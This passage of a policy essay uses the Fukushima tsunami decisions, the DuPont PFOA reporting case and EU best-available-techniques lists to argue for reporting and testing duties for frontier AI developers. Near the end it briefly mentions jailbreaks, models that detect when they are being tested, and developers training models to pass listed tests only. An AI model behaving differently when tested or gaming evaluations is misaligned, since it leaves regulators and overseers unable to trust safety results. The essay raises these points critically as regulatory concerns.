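| State of the art | What is technically advanced, even without general recognition | The facts are harder to establish |
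| State of science and technology | What current scientific knowledge requires as well | Experts may still disagree |

German nuclear law uses the highest level. The EU Code's "state of the art" refers to the forefront of research, so it is closer to this level than to the German court's middle level. The court defended open wording, arguing that rigid rules would hold back both technology and safety. It required the probability of an accident to be lower the worse the consequences would be, though it didn't demand absolute safety. It also expected the authorities to keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge changed, and held that new developments may oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision.

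At Fukushima, the civil engineers' method was close to a generally recognised rule, because it had become the usual way to estimate tsunami heights for nuclear plants. The government panel's assessment was newer science that the profession hadn't fully accepted. Miura interpreted Japanese law much as the German court had interpreted German law. In his view, it required operators to use the latest scientific knowledge and to err on the side of safety where there was uncertainty. The majority instead asked what protection people had considered adequate before the accident, a test closer to the lowest level.

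Even the highest level doesn't specify which scientists to believe when they disagree, so a court still has to decide whether a view with an average weight of 0.6 is part of current knowledge. Miura concluded that a view needn't be established to count, as long as experts had reached it by a sound method and the possible disaster was serious enough.

Japan changed its law after the accident. The state had argued that the old law didn't let the minister order corrections to a plant's basic design after licensing it. Article 43-3-23 of the amended reactor law lets the new Nuclear Regulation Authority order safety measures if an existing plant no longer meets the criteria for a licence. So when the Authority updates those criteria in response to new knowledge, it can apply them to old reactors as well as new ones.

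The stricter rules have affected TEPCO at another plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In June 2025 it postponed restarting one reactor there because it expected to miss an October deadline for new facilities to deal with severe accidents and would then have had to shut the reactor down again, according to CNIC. Under a rule like this, delay costs the operator money. But someone still has to turn a new study into a criterion, and the Authority could hesitate over a disputed assessment as its predecessor did.

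### When more study is a reason to wait

TEPCO's request for more study wasn't unreasonable in itself. The wall would have been a huge project, and the engineers had admitted that the assessment gave no clear grounds. An analysis for TEPCO in 2004 had put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors slightly below one in 100,000 a year. If that was right, the risk over a three-year wait was about 0.003 percent. But the method was still experimental, and the analysts had simply given the panel's view and the opposing view equal weight.

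Further study is most useful when its result could change the decision. Suppose the society had polled the seismologists again and the average weight for the panel's view had fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. That might have been a reason not to build the wall, but hardly to leave the emergency generators unprotected, since experts would still have given the panel a substantial chance of being right. TEPCO could therefore have studied the case for the wall while it sealed doors or, as the shareholders suggested (Taipei Times, 2025), put an emergency power source on higher ground.

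The clearest sign that TEPCO was postponing a decision is that it kept relying on the old method while it waited. In 2009 it updated its estimate with the civil engineers' 2002 method, got 5.4 to 6.1 metres, and took precautions against a tsunami of that size. The disputed study would not affect the plant's defences until somebody confirmed it, although the old method was also in doubt. A company that honestly doesn't know which of two estimates is right would normally take some precautions against the worse one.

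TEPCO's engineers also expected the regulator's reviewers to insist on the panel's view. If a company's own experts think it will have to accept a finding, another study mainly affects when it has to pay. Waiting might still be defensible if the company sets a deadline for the answer. TEPCO planned to act on the society's result, but the court records give no date by which it would have decided without one. More than two and a half years later, the study was unfinished.

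TEPCO's decision to wait would have been easier to defend if the reviewer had been independent. The society had expertise, but the assessment contradicted the society's own method, and the subcommittee behind that method included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies. This doesn't show that the society would have been biased. Telling the regulator about the 15.7-metre result in 2008 would also have made the decision easier to defend, because the regulator could then have decided whether the plant was safe enough to run in the meantime.

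Some of TEPCO's other research was more clearly worthwhile. In 2009 and 2010 it surveyed the coast for sediment left by a great tsunami in 869 and found none in southern Fukushima Prefecture. This was new physical evidence about how far the tsunami had reached, although it couldn't rule out a different earthquake closer to the plant.

AI developers have less excuse than TEPCO for a long wait, because they can test most disputed findings within weeks and don't have to search for traces of ancient disasters. They can also add a temporary filter or restrict access to a model much more easily than TEPCO could stop a reactor. If an outside team reports that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer doubts the result, it could reasonably ask an independent laboratory to repeat the test within 30 days. It could also decide beforehand which results would make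 it withdraw the model, tell the AI Office, and block the relevant questions until the results are in. If it commissions the same test without a deadline and leaves both the model and its risk conclusion unchanged, it is doing much the same thing as TEPCO did in July 2008.

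## Chemicals and industrial plants: a duty to report findings and an official list of best techniques

TEPCO kept its 15.7-metre tsunami calculation from its regulator for almost three years. American chemicals law has required companies to report alarming findings promptly since 1977. EU law on industrial pollution addresses a different weakness of open standards, disagreement over what the state of the art is, by having officials write it down.

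### Thirty days to tell the regulator

Under Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. This standard is about as open to interpretation as the EU Code's "reasonable grounds", and companies asked for as many "bright lines" as possible. The EPA provided several in its guidance in the Federal Register (2003).

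"Immediately" generally means within 30 calendar days. A company shouldn't wait for conclusive proof, though the evidence should reliably link the effect to the chemical. It can't count the chemical's economic benefits when it decides whether a risk is substantial. For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, the EPA treats a chemical's presence on the market as sufficient evidence that people are exposed to it.

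The guidance also defines what a company knows more clearly than the EU Code's phrase "becomes aware" does. A company has information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has it. The company is also responsible for information that a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to have.

Employees who understand such a finding must also report it, unless their company has an internal procedure for passing findings on. Under such a procedure, the company must tell the employee in writing whether it sent the report to the EPA and, if it didn't, that the employee may do so. If a manager at an AI company with the same rule shelved a researcher's alarming test result, the company would have to tell the researcher in writing that it hadn't reported the result and that the researcher could.

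The guidance doesn't bind anyone, but the duty in the Act does.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew.

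In 1981, 3M told DuPont, its customer, about a study in which the fetuses of rats exposed to PFOA had developed eye defects. DuPont then monitored seven workers who had been exposed to the chemical while pregnant. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes or nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove much, but DuPont had decided beforehand that a defect rate of 20 percent would be alarming, and the rate was 29 percent. DuPont moved women out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities.

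In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in local tap water. Executives met that May to choose between giving up the chemical and continuing with or without equipment to reduce emissions. They chose to continue without the equipment, and production more than doubled. Later tests found more PFOA in the water than DuPont's own guideline of one part per billion allowed. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

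DuPont had several chances to disclose what it knew. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced penalties if they searched their files and handed over old findings. The industry sent in about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. DuPont took part and settled in 1996, but it didn't hand over the data on pregnant workers. In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and the company left the data out again.

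The EPA finally got the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for local residents. More than three years later, the EPA (2004) brought a complaint against DuPont for failing to report what it knew about the pregnant workers and the drinking water, and for answering incompletely in 1997.

### From $184 million to $10 million

The Act allowed a penalty of up to $25,000 for each day a company failed to report, rising to $27,500 from early 1997. In its settlement memo of December 2005, EPA explained why it didn't expect to collect anything close to the maximum. The penalty for the data on pregnant workers alone depended on two legal disputes, one about how serious the violation was and the other about how far back the penalties could go.

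| What a judge might decide | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Full daily rate from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183.8 million |
| Full rate, but only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| The whole period, but at one-thirtieth of the rate | $6.1 million |
| Five years at one-thirtieth of the rate | $0.55 million |
| The EPA sued too late | Nothing |

The full rate applied only if DuPont's silence had "directly disrupted" the EPA's work on risk. DuPont was ready to argue that it hadn't, because the company had already submitted similar data from animals and the human data merely confirmed them. The EPA answered that it had never before had human evidence of PFOA passing from mother to fetus. An AI developer could make an argument much like DuPont's about an outside test that found a known weakness in a new setting.

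The claim about drinking water was weaker, partly through the EPA's own fault. During its amnesty, the agency had issued so many notices, letters and amendments that the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of them. DuPont could therefore argue that the EPA had waived the duty to report contamination or hadn't given fair notice of it. The AI Office may also need to keep revising its guidance, which could give developers similar arguments.

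The EPA (2005) settled with DuPont for a $10.25 million penalty, plus $6.25 million that the company would spend on research and school science projects. By then the case covered eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). The penalty was the largest the agency had ever obtained in administrative proceedings and more than ten times its previous record under section 8(e).

Grist's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million for hiding chemical’s risks* reported that environmentalists called the $16.5 million settlement woefully inadequate and complained that DuPont didn't have to admit liability. In 1984, DuPont had estimated that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The settlement equaled between four and nine weeks of that profit, without adjusting for two decades of inflation.

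The delay made the penalty look even smaller to the executives who met in 1984. Shapira and Zingales discount later payments at 9.8 percent a year, so $10.25 million in 2005 was worth about $1.4 million in 1984. The equipment to burn off the emissions would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.

Private lawsuits cost DuPont much more, including about $670 million in 2017. Shapira and Zingales calculate that everything DuPont eventually paid was worth about $100 million in 1984, compared with $19 million for the equipment. Polluting was therefore the cheaper choice if executives put the chance of getting caught below 19 percent. Nobody knows what odds the executives assumed, but Shapira and Zingales think it took an unlikely series of events to expose the company.

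Still, the case seems to have had some effect on other companies. After filing the complaint, the EPA noticed a significant increase in section 8(e) reports and in useful information that companies weren't required to send. The agency also kept tightening its limits once it had better information about PFOA. The level at which DuPont had to provide people near the plant with clean water fell from 150 parts per billion in 2002 to 0.5 in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*.

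The duty's biggest weakness is that it discourages companies from studying risks, since a company that never does the study has nothing to report. This is presumably why DuPont's executives preferred to wait for a lawsuit. Companies can also use the word "substantial" as an excuse, by admitting they have evidence of some risk but denying they have evidence of a substantial one.

### Findings that somebody else has published

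Section 8(e) doesn't require a company to report a finding that it got entirely from a scientific journal, a research database or the American news media. The EPA can read these sources itself and would gain little from many companies sending it the same article. Companies also don't have to report results that merely confirm a well-established effect.

Most of the findings in earlier sections, such as XBOW's article on GPT-5 or a university's jailbreak paper, would fall under this exemption. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 wouldn't, because Amazon's researchers hadn't published it when Anthropic received it.

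But the exemption covers only information that comes "in its entirety" from public sources. Suppose a university publishes a jailbreak that it tested on one company's model, and a second company tries it on its own model and finds that it works 60 percent of the time. The second company's result isn't public, so under a rule like section 8(e), the company would have to report it if it pointed to a substantial risk. A company could avoid reporting by not running the test, so the rule would also need a duty to test.

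According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont considered itself exempt from the duty to report as long as some public information about the substance existed. But the Act exempts a company only if it actually knows that the EPA has been adequately informed.

### Europe's list of best techniques

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers power stations, refineries, chemical works and other large plants. Each needs a permit with conditions based on the "best available techniques", which the industry does not define alone. A technique is available only if the industry could use it at scale on economically and technically viable terms. This standard is less demanding than the EU Code's "state of the art" and closer to its "best practice".

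The process has five main steps:

1. A European Commission office in Seville brings together national regulators, companies and environmental groups, who agree on what the document should cover.
2. Plants fill in questionnaires about their techniques and emissions.
3. The office writes drafts, the group comments on them, and a final meeting settles most of the disputes.
4. A wider forum gives its opinion, national governments vote on the conclusions, and the Commission adopts them.
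5. Within four years, the authorities must reconsider the permits of plants whose main activity the conclusions cover, update them where necessary and make sure the plants comply.

The conclusions are specific enough for an inspector to check compliance with a measuring instrument. For example, the conclusions for large combustion plants give a range of less than 1 to 7 micrograms of mercury per cubic metre of flue gas for the biggest existing lignite-fired plants. An authority can allow higher emissions if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the range disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

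The first four steps often take three to five years, but the combustion document took longer. The group first met in October 2011, the Commission adopted the conclusions in July 2017, and plants had until August 2021 to comply, almost ten years after the start. Poland, which burns a lot of coal, challenged the conclusions in court and won in January 2021 because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules. The judges left the conclusions in force while the Commission prepared a replacement.

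The Commission aims to update each document within eight years. Under the Directive, authorities must reconsider an individual plant's permit sooner if its pollution is serious enough to call for new limits. The Directive also requires authorities to follow developments in the best techniques, so regulators as well as companies must look for new information.

A 2024 revision, which member states had to write into national law by 1 July 2026, requires authorities to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve. Authorities could previously pick any limit within the range, and many chose the weakest. If a lignite plant could get down to 3 micrograms of mercury, its permit can no longer allow 7. The revision also requires the maximum fine for the most serious violations to be at least 3 percent of the company's annual turnover in the EU.

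The revision also tries to ensure that new technology is identified sooner. A new centre in Seville collects information on innovative techniques and assesses how mature they are. Plants can test an emerging technique under relaxed limits for up to 30 months, up from nine. But the four-year period for reviewing permits remains.

### Speed, clarity and cost

| | Section 8(e) | Best available techniques |
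|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 days after the company obtains the finding | Often seven years or more until plants must comply |
| Clarity | The company judges whether a risk is "substantial" | Mostly numerical limits |
| Cost | About 27 hours of work for a first report, by the EPA's estimate | Years of negotiation, then new equipment |
| What the company must do | Tell the regulator | Meet the new limits |
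| How it can fail | The company keeps quiet | The document is out of date |

Section 8(e) puts little burden on companies because it only requires them to report their findings. DuPont could have sent the EPA its data in 1981 and gone on making Teflon exactly as before, at least until the agency responded. The European system requires companies to change their plants, so they argue over every number, and the documents take a long time to finish as a result.

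### What exists for AI

The United States briefly had something like section 8(e) for frontier models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests, including attempts to misuse the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. New York dropped a similar duty, to report failed safeguards, when it amended the RAISE Act.

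The EU Code requires developers to report serious incidents, but the AI Office learns of other findings mainly through updated Model Reports. By then the developer has accepted that the finding undermined its justification and has finished a new assessment. Under a duty modelled on section 8(e), the developer would have to report a credible finding within 30 days and could argue afterwards about what it meant.

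If a developer filed 50 reports a year and each took 27 hours, the work would occupy less than one full-time employee. Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The EPA can generally publish the health data it receives, but a regulator with a file of unfixed jailbreaks would have to guard it from criminals and foreign spies. The regulator could reduce the danger by first asking for only the success rate and type of attack, then requesting the prompts if it needed them.

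An official list of the best techniques is further off. Developers, academics and campaigners commented on successive drafts of the Code, in a process similar to the one in Seville, and it took only about nine months. But the Code calls for developers to use state-of-the-art tests without listing which tests qualify. The AI Act lets the AI Office encourage updates to the Code, and the Office could also publish its own guidance.

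Formal technical standards would probably be slower. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. *Boiling the Frog* found that the Commission had not yet requested standards for frontier models.

A list that took three years to write would be nearly useless for testing what models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the tasks would become about 200 times longer in three years, and every test on the list would be too easy before anyone had to use it.

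Other parts of testing change more slowly. Developers will still need to record how many attempts a tester made, give testers enough time and tools, and check whether the model detected the test. A document setting these requirements could last for years. The tests and jailbreaks could go in an annex that the AI Office updates every month or so without reopening the rest of the document. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, already keeps a similar list for software. It adds flaws once it has evidence that attackers are using them, and federal agencies must fix each one by a set date, often within weeks.

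If the list is short, developers could train their models to pass the listed tests and do nothing more. The AI Office would have to treat the list as a minimum and keep applying the Code's open standard beyond it. It would also need to learn quickly which new techniques matter, and mandatory reports would help. If three developers told the Office in the same month that a published jailbreak worked on their models, it could add the technique to the annex and require other developers to test for it.
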